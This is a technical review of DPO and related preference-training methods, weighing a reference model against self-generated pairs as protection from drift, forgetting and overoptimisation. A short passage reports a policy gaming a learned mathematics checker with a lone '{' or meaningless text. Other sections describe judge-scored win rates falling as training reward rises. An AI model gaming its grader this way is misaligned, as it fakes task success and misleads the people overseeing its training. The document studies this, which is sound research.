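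On this view, training has to keep the policy near the labelled answers, and the reference is well suited to doing that. When the starting model wrote the pairs, πref(y|x) is also the probability that an answer like y got into the labelled data. The reference would therefore be more useful with self-generated pairs than with pairs from other models, where its probabilities are a weaker guide to what the judge has seen.

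### Weakening the reference

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who varied β and then removed the reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Other models wrote the answers, GPT-4 scored them, and no new answers were sampled during training. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to about 800 instructions against GPT-4's own answers, with a correction for length. Ranking accuracy in the table is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

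| β | Mistral 7B: score | Mistral 7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 7B: score | Tulu 2 7B: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that developers of similar models had used, so a strong pull towards the reference can also hurt quality. Below the best value, quality fell quickly even though ranking accuracy kept rising. At β = 0.005, both models agreed with GPT-4 about other models' answers more often than at any other setting, but their own answers got worse or became incoherent. This is good evidence that fitting the pairs is not enough to keep a model's writing sound.

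This is weaker evidence that the protection has to come from a reference, because lowering β also makes each pair influence training for longer. At β = 0.005, the margin has to rise by 200 to reduce a pair's weight as much as a rise of 10 does at β = 0.1. A lower learning rate or a shorter run might also have limited the damage. Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, but this did not prevent the damage.

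### Removing the reference

For the Mistral model, Liu and colleagues also tried the loss −log σ(βΔθ), which omits Δref and doesn't normalise for length. Its best score was 12.84, with answers averaging 745 tokens. DPO's best score was 16.25, with answers averaging 359 tokens. Before training, the model's answers averaged 205 tokens.

The best β for the reference-free loss was 100, against 0.01 for DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that higher entropy, meaning a more even spread of probability over answers, helps prevent degeneration. The weight on each pair may be a simpler explanation. At β = 100, the weight drops below 0.01 once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 0.05, so training on a pair practically stops once the policy ranks it correctly. This also limits how far the policy moves, but the limit doesn't depend on the starting model. The weighting could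 also explain the length. A long preferred answer usually starts with a much lower total log-probability than a short rejected one, and the policy can close the gap by making long answers more likely in general.

A third loss, which used the starting model's probability for the answer *without the prompt* as the reference, scored 13.63 at 389 tokens. This reference can't measure how well an answer suits the prompt, but its log-probability falls with each extra token much as the policy's does, so most of the effect of length cancels. The comparison suggests that much of the harm Liu and colleagues saw from removing the reference came from losing this cancellation. The cancellation should also help with self-generated pairs, since two answers from the same model can differ greatly in length.

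### Why no reference means a uniform reference

Liu and colleagues prove that removing the reference from the loss amounts to replacing the KL penalty of RLHF with a bonus for entropy. The new objective is to maximise

(average of r(x,y) over answers from πθ) + β · H(πθ)

where the entropy H(πθ) is the average of −log πθ(y|x) over the policy's own answers. The best policy is now proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β), with no factor of πref. Solving for the reward gives r = β · log π∗ + β · log Z(x), and since Z(x) cancels within a pair as before, what remains is −log σ(βΔθ).

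The same objective has a KL penalty hidden in it. Suppose answers have a maximum length, so that there are N possible strings, and let u be the model that gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

KL(πθ‖u) = log N − H(πθ)

Since log N is a constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from u, the uniform distribution over all N possible responses. Dropping the reference model therefore makes u the reference in the derivation, and u is a very poor one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 400 tokens as of 399, so nearly all of u's probability is on nonsense of the maximum length.

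Under a real reference model, nonsense stays improbable unless its reward is very high. Under u, a nonsense string and a fluent one with equal rewards get equal probability, so only the verdicts can provide evidence against nonsense. Self-generated pairs provide very little of this evidence, because the starting model hardly ever writes nonsense. A reference-free model presumably stays fluent because it begins fluent and training ends before it has changed much.

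Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from the same objective and treat its length normalisation and target margin as practical additions outside the derivation. They note that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus for an answer increases as its probability shrinks and does not pull the policy back. In their reinforcement learning runs, the entropy bonus did not reliably prevent overoptimisation. This difference is probably smaller in DPO, because the pull from Δref levels off before it can outweigh the push on a pair.

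### Single tokens can still move a long way

DPO compares whole answers, so even with the reference in place it doesn't limit the change to any one token. If one token's log-probability falls by 10 and those of 200 others rise by 0.05 each, the answer's total log-probability and the loss stay the same. Liu and colleagues found changes of this kind. As β shrank, a small set of tokens moved much further than the rest, and they point out that an average shift of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the token that ends an answer fell most. It fell further at smaller β, which fits the longer answers they saw at those values.

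An exact KL(πθ‖πref) penalty would do little to prevent this either. If the reference gives a token a 1% chance at some position and the policy never produces it there, the divergence at that position is only about 0.01. The problem remains with self-generated pairs, because the loss still sums log-probabilities over the whole answer.

### What the pairs have to cover

The theoretical case for the reference depends on coverage, and most of it comes from Song and colleagues. They score a policy by its average true reward minus β · KL(πθ‖πref). Let ε be the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward on answers sampled from the reference, and let C be the largest factor by which any allowed policy can raise an answer's probability above the reference's. They prove that DPO's policy scores at most a constant times C · √ε below the best policy.

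For language models, C is enormous unless something restricts the policies. When each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.8 under the reference, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If the network could learn to give that answer every time, C would have to exceed 10¹⁹, which would make the bound useless.

RLHF needs less. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference does, and the reference pays no penalty. Moving away from it can raise the average score by at most 2R, so

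KL(πθ‖πref) ≤ 2R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The factor C then only has to hold for policies within that limit, so it can be much smaller. RLHF gets this advantage without any new verdicts, because the reward model can come from the same old pairs. The developer measures the KL divergence on fresh samples from the policy and can keep the scores bounded by clipping them, whereas DPO does neither.

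These results assume that both answers in each pair come from πref, so they apply to self-generated data. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) states both coverage conditions under the same assumption. If another model wrote the pairs, the implicit reward could be inaccurate on πref's own answers even before the policy moved away from πref. Sampling from πref removes that source of error, but not the error on answers that πref rarely writes.

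With unlimited data, the problem would disappear. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has a single best policy when the sampler and the reference both give every answer nonzero probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that quality matters as well as coverage. In its simplified model, training gets a stronger signal when good answers are sampled more often. A starting model that rarely writes good answers would then be a poor source of pairs, even if those pairs match the policy well.

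### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

If DPO's weakness is that it compares the policy with the reference model only on old answers, a natural remedy is to compare them on new ones too. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, does this by keeping the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adding a separate penalty on KL(πθ‖πref). At each step the current policy writes answers to some prompts, and HyPO estimates the penalty's gradient from the two models' log-probabilities for those answers, so nobody has to judge them.

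The earlier example with answers a, b and c shows why this helps. Policy 2 put 94% of its probability on the unjudged answer c, and the DPO loss did not distinguish it from policy 1. But 94% of fresh samples from policy 2 would be c, each with a log-ratio of 2.24, so the penalty would push c's probability down.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts with human verdicts. The pairs were fixed and not self-generated. They trained each model for one pass over the data, repeated each run three times, and had GPT-4 judge the results:

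| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(πθ‖πref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO's length-controlled score was 30.7 and DPO's was 28.4.

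This is some of the best evidence that staying near the reference is useful. It is also evidence against the idea that DPO already keeps the model there, because both methods had the same reference in the loss and the explicit penalty still reduced the KL divergence by 29% to 40%. But the penalty requires the model to generate text during training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

### Overoptimisation with the reference in place

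DPO runs often get worse with further training even though they include the reference, so the reference is not enough to protect the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the fixed TL;DR pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a third reference-based method, SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As KL(πθ‖πref) grew, win rates rose and then fell. In the runs with the loosest constraint, quality peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

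The decline followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a proxy reward model. The win rate is roughly d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A developer would have trouble spotting that peak from the training statistics, because DPO's loss and the accuracy of its implicit reward were only weakly related to the win rate.

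Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to the problem described earlier, that some policies with equal loss favour answers outside the pairs. They tested this on a toy task with a small recurrent network and a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

The strength of the reference constraint, set by β, still mattered. A larger β led to a smaller KL divergence, and the early decline came when the constraint was loose. IPO, whose loss rises again when the margin overshoots, stayed closer to the reference at the same β. It was also less prone to overoptimisation, and showed little or none with the largest model. So a reference can slow the drift, but developers still have to choose β and the length of training well.

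Even when the reference and β are fixed, the mix of pairs can determine whether DPO raises or lowers the average reward. In the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, the starting policy's average reward is 1. With ten comparisons for each pairing of answers, DPO raised it to 1.17. With the same reference, but 50 comparisons between the second-best and worst answers and five for each of the other two pairings, DPO lowered it to 0.895.

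A reference that is updated between training rounds can also pass on errors. Developers often use the latest policy as the next reference, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy verdicts have distorted that policy, its bias carries into the next round's objective.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, accept that the policy should stay where the verdicts are informative, but argue that the KL divergence is the wrong way to measure this. Let ρ(y) = πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x), and suppose that the reward learned from the pairs has some error on each answer. Writing Eref for the average over the reference's answers, the average size of the error on the policy's answers is

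Eref[ρ · |error|] ≤ √( Eref[ρ²] · Eref[error²] )

Self-generated pairs help keep the second factor small. The first factor, Eref[ρ²], depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. It equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, defined here as ½ · Eref[(ρ − 1)²]. The KL divergence is the policy's average of log ρ, so it can stay small while Eref[ρ²] becomes huge. For example, an answer with a policy probability of 0.01 and a ρ of 22,000 adds 0.1 to the KL divergence but 220 to Eref[ρ²].

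The χPO method replaces log ρ in the DPO loss with ρ + log ρ and clips extreme values. This corresponds to penalising the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

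One of their examples uses pairs sampled from the reference, so it applies directly to self-generated data. With ten pairs, it looks like this:

| Answer | Probability under the reference | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 12% chance that neither the good nor the bad answer appears in any of the ten pairs. The data then fit the true and the mistaken rewards equally well. Suppose training settles on the mistaken ones. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the bad answer 94% probability, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The combined penalty limits the bad answer to 26%, and the average rises to 0.36 because the safe answer gains probability. Raising β to 0.5 brings the KL policy's average up to 0.33, so in a case this small a better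 β closes most of the gap. Huang and colleagues show that as the number of pairs grows and the good and bad answers become rarer in proportion, DPO approaches the safe answer's reward far more slowly than χPO, even with the best β for each.

Their experiment used the fixed TL;DR pairs and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the evaluator and three runs per setting:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
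|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. It becomes large when training is long or β is small, and at the same β the χPO policy also stayed closer to the reference. However, Çağatan and Akgün report in passing, without details, that they could not reproduce the χ² results, so it is hard to tell whether the method or their implementation was at fault. DPO's collapse at small β agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw on other models and data, but χPO's resistance to it is less certain. Since χPO computes its penalty from πref, a successful replication would support strengthening the reference term rather than dropping the reference.

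## The case that self-generated data protect the model without it

On the second view, a model that trains only on its own answers should stay near its starting point even with no reference model in the loss. It already assigns those answers fairly high probability. Training makes some of them more likely and others less likely, but no outside text teaches the model a different way of writing. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new answers throughout training, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to DPO.

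### Choosing among likely answers is a small change

Suppose a checker marks each answer right or wrong. A developer could sample from the starting model, π₀, discard the wrong answers and train on the rest. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the remaining answers follow the distribution closest to π₀, as measured by KL(π‖π₀), among all policies that are always right. If S is the set of right answers, then for any such policy π,

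KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₀ restricted to S) − log π₀(S)

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero when π keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among the right answers. The smallest possible change is therefore −log π₀(S), which depends only on how often the starting model was right. This minimum is 0.51 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 4.6 for one that is right 1% of the time.

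In the earlier example, the starting model gives answers a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If a and c are right, keeping only the correct samples raises a to 0.83 and c to 0.17, with a KL divergence of 0.51 from the starting model. Training on an outside writer who always answers c would also make the model always right, but with a KL divergence of 2.3.

To extend the lemma to reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as filtering the current policy's answers and then fitting the policy to those that remain. They prove that repeating these two steps leads to the always-right policy closest to π₀. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and an exact or nearly exact fit at every step. It also assumes that the policies form an exponential family, which the main text describes more loosely as a convex family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge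 that neural networks don't generally satisfy this last condition.

Ordinary gradient steps don't fit the filtered answers exactly either. Suppose the policy in the example is a table with one adjustable score per answer. Each step then raises a's score faster than c's, because the policy samples a more often. By the time b's probability has fallen to 1%, a is about 33 times as likely as c, up from 5 times at the start. The KL divergence is 0.55, compared with a minimum of 0.46 for that success rate. The policy still samples answers that were likely at the start, but it loses some of the variety it should keep according to the theorem.

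### Forgetting in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the current policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. A checker gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1, and the loss had no KL penalty. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry.

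They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, over dozens of runs with different settings. As GRPO improved the model on a new task, its scores on those benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only by losing old abilities, and the loss was worst after training on mathematics.

Forgetting tracked KL(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71 for the language models and 0.96 in a toy setting, where a small image network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. The theorem uses the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), but the mismatch may not matter much, since that direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy setting (R² = 0.93).

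Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy setting to test whether the sampling itself matters. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so they could choose correct labels as close as possible to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that training data close enough to what the model already does can protect old abilities without constant resampling, which is encouraging for DPO on a fixed batch.

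Shenfeld and colleagues also compared four methods on the chemistry task, to separate the effect of who writes the answers from the effect of learning from wrong answers:

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No | Small |
| SFT | GPT-4o | No | Large |
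| SimPO | GPT-4o for right answers, an outside model for wrong ones | Yes | Large |

The two methods that used the policy's own answers reached the same accuracy with much less drift. This is good evidence for training on the policy's own answers, but it isn't evidence against SimPO on self-generated pairs, because the model being trained wrote neither answer in the SimPO pairs. The comparison also had no DPO run, so it can't show whether a reference model would have reduced the drift.

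### How fresh the answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, included the case closest to one-batch DPO. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes, a method they call Self-SFT. They compared it with SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and with GRPO, which sampled afresh at every step. The three training tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks other than the one the model trained on:

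| Model | Training task | Self-SFT | SFT on Llama 70B's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

The GRPO runs in the table included a KL penalty with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. This supports the view that the penalty was not what prevented forgetting.

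The Self-SFT results are much less favourable to one-batch training. By the lemma, the filtered answers come from the closest policy that is always right, yet training on them caused severe forgetting on two of the three tasks. The lemma describes their distribution with unlimited samples. With at most five answers per prompt, SFT can keep making those particular texts more likely, which moves the model away from the distribution they came from.

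Chen and colleagues prevented most of this forgetting by sampling new answers from the current model only once per pass, at the start, in a variant called Iterative-SFT. Two Qwen models trained this way reached accuracy comparable to or better than SFT's on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found worse forgetting with a fixed batch. A model trained with SFT on successful answers from the initial "self-teacher", a copy of the model that also receives feedback, lost more of its earlier abilities than one trained on-policy.

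Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation between KL(π₀‖π) and the loss of accuracy was 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit). On MMLU, Self-SFT led to a smaller KL divergence than SFT in both small models but caused more forgetting. A small KL divergence on the training task therefore does not reliably show that a model has kept its other abilities.

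### Learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of the difference between these methods. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) tested this with distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. The study separately varied the source of the answers, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss and the learning rate, with three runs per setting.

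With 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers and 1-billion-parameter students, average accuracy on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers mattered much less than the learning rate. In further runs on arithmetic, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own in nearly every matched comparison.

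These results don't overturn the earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for GRPO and SFT and compared the best trade-offs each reached, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain their result. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model then learned the new task less well, even over ten passes. A distilled student gets the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, so it may learn enough with small steps. Still, comparisons of self-generated and outside pairs need matched learning rates to show that lower drift comes from who wrote the answers.

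### Why reinforcement learning recipes drop the KL penalty

Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove that a model training on its own answers needs no reference, because the developers mostly give other reasons for the change. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe that later work often uses as a baseline, drops the penalty because training on long reasoning can take the model far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. That reason is almost the opposite of the argument that the model stays close to its starting point without a penalty.

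Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, because its purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument, and both papers add that removing the reference saves memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it mainly for that reason, since the policy and the reference could not both fit on two H100 GPUs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) removes the penalty so that the policy can explore behaviours its starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early.

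Results without the penalty are mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 54.0% without it. With the paper's own reward, the average was 54.1% with the penalty and 53.3% without it. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, and found that reasoning improved faster early in training without the penalty. With further training, reasoning scores declined, and performance on general benchmarks was worse than with the penalty.

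Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR* that fresh answers and a reliable checker don't prevent overoptimisation either. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, its training reward kept rising while its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell after an early peak. They then restarted from the best checkpoint, used that checkpoint as the reference and added a KL penalty weighted by β. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

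They attribute this to the policy concentrating on a few kinds of solution, which KL(πθ‖πref) penalises only lightly if those solutions were already likely under the reference. Adding one correct answer from the reference model to each group of fresh answers stabilised training. In this case the data protected the model better than the penalty did, but the answers that helped came from the older reference checkpoint rather than the current policy.

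With a learned judge, training on the policy's own answers can go wrong much faster. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model checked the answers. The policy learned to pass the check with a single character such as "{" or with long meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. Such answers may be very unlikely under the starting model, but once the policy produces a few and the judge rewards them, further training makes them common. Many DPO pipelines also use a learned judge, so the main argument for dropping the penalty in reasoning tasks doesn't apply to them.

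### What carries over to DPO

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of pairs before training as a less compute-intensive alternative to sampling throughout. Using a single batch removes two safeguards that reinforcement learning gets from fresh samples.

One argument is that when the policy writes its own pairs, training pushes less on an answer as it becomes rare. If a wrong answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, the policy writes it 1,000 times less often, so training almost stops pushing it down. In a fixed set of pairs, the rejected answer comes up on every pass, and the same 1,000-fold drop only lowers DPO's weight on the pair from 0.50 to 0.33 at β = 0.1 if the preferred answer's probability stays the same. Training can therefore keep pushing down an answer that the policy has practically stopped writing, and the lost probability may go to answers that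 no judge has seen.

Sampling new pairs during training also lets an accurate judge mark down new mistakes as they appear. A fixed batch doesn't include mistakes the model develops later, and the KL-like pull in DPO's own loss becomes less accurate as the pairs become stale.

DPO runs, however, often use much smaller steps than the Self-SFT runs in which models forgot so much. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DPO for one pass per batch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs made two passes, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models and 10⁻⁴ for the smaller ones. Learning rates are not directly comparable across losses, but the Self-SFT results probably overstate how much a model would forget in a typical one-batch DPO run.

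The few direct observations of forgetting under DPO suggest that it can be mild even when other models write the pairs. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs from a smaller model, aya-3B, and found no catastrophic forgetting. Those pairs improved results by at most 1.7 points, while EuroLLM's own pairs did better in 10 of 14 settings. *Thomson* (2026) found that SFT could rapidly degrade general abilities even with a broad mix of data, whereas DPO on off-policy pairs was much more robust.

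If DPO forgets little even on outside pairs, then sampling from the model itself can't be the only thing preventing forgetting. The reference, the small steps and the shape of the loss might also help prevent it. Separating these effects would require comparing self-generated and outside pairs, each with and without a reference, at matched learning rates. Neither *CroCo* nor *Thomson* reports such a comparison in its account of forgetting.

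### When a model's own pairs help less

Protection from drift is also of limited value if the model learns little from its own pairs. Sun and colleagues compared self-generated pairs with UltraFeedback pairs, which other models wrote. They sampled two answers per prompt from the policy and had PairRM, a small preference model, label both datasets. All runs used DPO with β = 0.01 and the starting checkpoint as the reference. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, along with how often PairRM preferred the model's own answers to those in UltraFeedback:

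| Model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback pairs | Own pairs | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Only Llama 3, which started out strongest, gained more from its own pairs. The three weakest models scored slightly lower after training on theirs, even with the reference in the loss. With about 800 test prompts, changes of less than a point could be noise, but Phi-2's drop of 1.6 points is less likely to be. A weak model may rarely write a good answer, so many of its pairs can only train it to prefer the better of two poor answers.

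The advantage can change during training. Zephyr scored 20.8 after one round on UltraFeedback pairs. A second round on its own pairs raised the score to 33.3, but a second round on more UltraFeedback pairs raised it only to 23.8. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse pairs to learn what the judge prefers, and later benefits more from high-quality ones.

To check that the effect wasn't simply due to Zephyr writing its own answers, Sun and colleagues also trained it on pairs from Llama 3. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about the same as its own pairs (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback pairs (12.7). Llama's answers were better than UltraFeedback's on average, so they attribute the smaller gain to a lack of diversity. They measure diversity by the policy's average log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected answers,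 which stayed near zero for both Zephyr's own pairs and Llama's. The measure is doubtful because large positive and negative margins on individual pairs would cancel out.

Their practical test for choosing between the two datasets is more convincing. The judge compares the model's current answers with those in the existing dataset, which takes about 3% as much compute as a pass of DPO training. In the first round, the test identified the better dataset for all five models. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. PairRM preferred Zephyr's answers 58% of the time, but UltraFeedback pairs raised its score by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for self-generated pairs. The test also depends on the judge's accuracy, so a developer whose judge overrates the model's style could choose self-generated pairs too early.

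## The case that the reference only sets a margin for each pair

The DPO loss uses only one number from the reference model for each pair, Δref. A developer could save these numbers, delete the model and still train the same policy. On the third view, the numbers set a target for each pair but don't keep the policy close to the reference model.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes preference losses in a common form,

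L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and m is a target margin. DPO fits this form if an answer's score is β · log πθ(y|x) and m is βΔref. SimPO uses the same constant m for every pair. DPO is then a reference-free loss with a separate target for each pair.

Many differences between reference models don't affect the loss. Suppose one reference gives the two answers in a pair probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both have a log-probability margin of 0.69, so training on this pair is the same with either, even though the second model is 100 times less likely to write either answer.

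### Premature satisfaction

If Δref is only a target, it can be a bad one. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and Δref = −3, where the reference assigns the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one. When training has raised the policy's margin to −1, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, but the policy still assigns the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. They see this premature satisfaction as a mismatch between training, which compares the policy with a reference, and use, where the policy generates text on its own.

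Whether the weight shrinks too early depends on the goal. If the judge prefers y⁺ 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2, and the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty has a margin of −3 + 2 = −1. DPO has then stopped at the margin its derivation implies. The low weight is a fault only if the preferred answer should become the more likely of the two, which RLHF doesn't require. That requirement would also be strange for answers of different lengths, since a good 400-token answer usually has a lower total probability than a bad 200-token one.

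The effect is also smaller at common settings than in the example. With β = 0.01, a pair that starts at Δref = −50 still has a weight of 0.38 when the policy's margin reaches zero.

Negative reference margins are common. With a SimPO-trained reference, 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had them. They should be common among self-generated pairs too, unless the judge nearly always prefers the answer that is more likely under the reference.

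### Clipping the reference margin

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues replace Δref with max(0, Δref). Pairs that the reference ranks correctly keep their DPO loss, and the others get the reference-free loss. In the example, this raises the weight at Δθ = −1 from 0.119 to 0.731. Clipping gives every pair the larger of its DPO weight and its reference-free weight. Yuan and colleagues call their method HyPO (Hybrid-DPO). It is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples.

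The cleanest comparison used Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with UltraFeedback pairs that other models wrote. The runs with and without clipping had the same starting model, reference, learning rate and β of 0.01. Clipping raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 28.8. The AlpacaEval score matters more, because Liu and colleagues had found that ranking accuracy can rise while answers get worse.

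The main experiments also used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and added a fixed margin of 10 to every pair. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Who wrote the pairs | DPO | SimPO | Clipped reference, with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | Other models | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | Other models | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
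| Mistral 7B Instruct | The model itself | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | The model itself | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Instruct models, Yuan and colleagues used pairs released by SimPO's developers, who had sampled one batch of answers from these models and scored them with a learned judge. The gain over DPO was smaller on these self-generated pairs (3.8 and 8.6 points) than on the other pairs (10.2 and 10.4 points). The 41.2% average relative gain that Yuan and colleagues report therefore overstates what a developer with self-generated pairs should expect.

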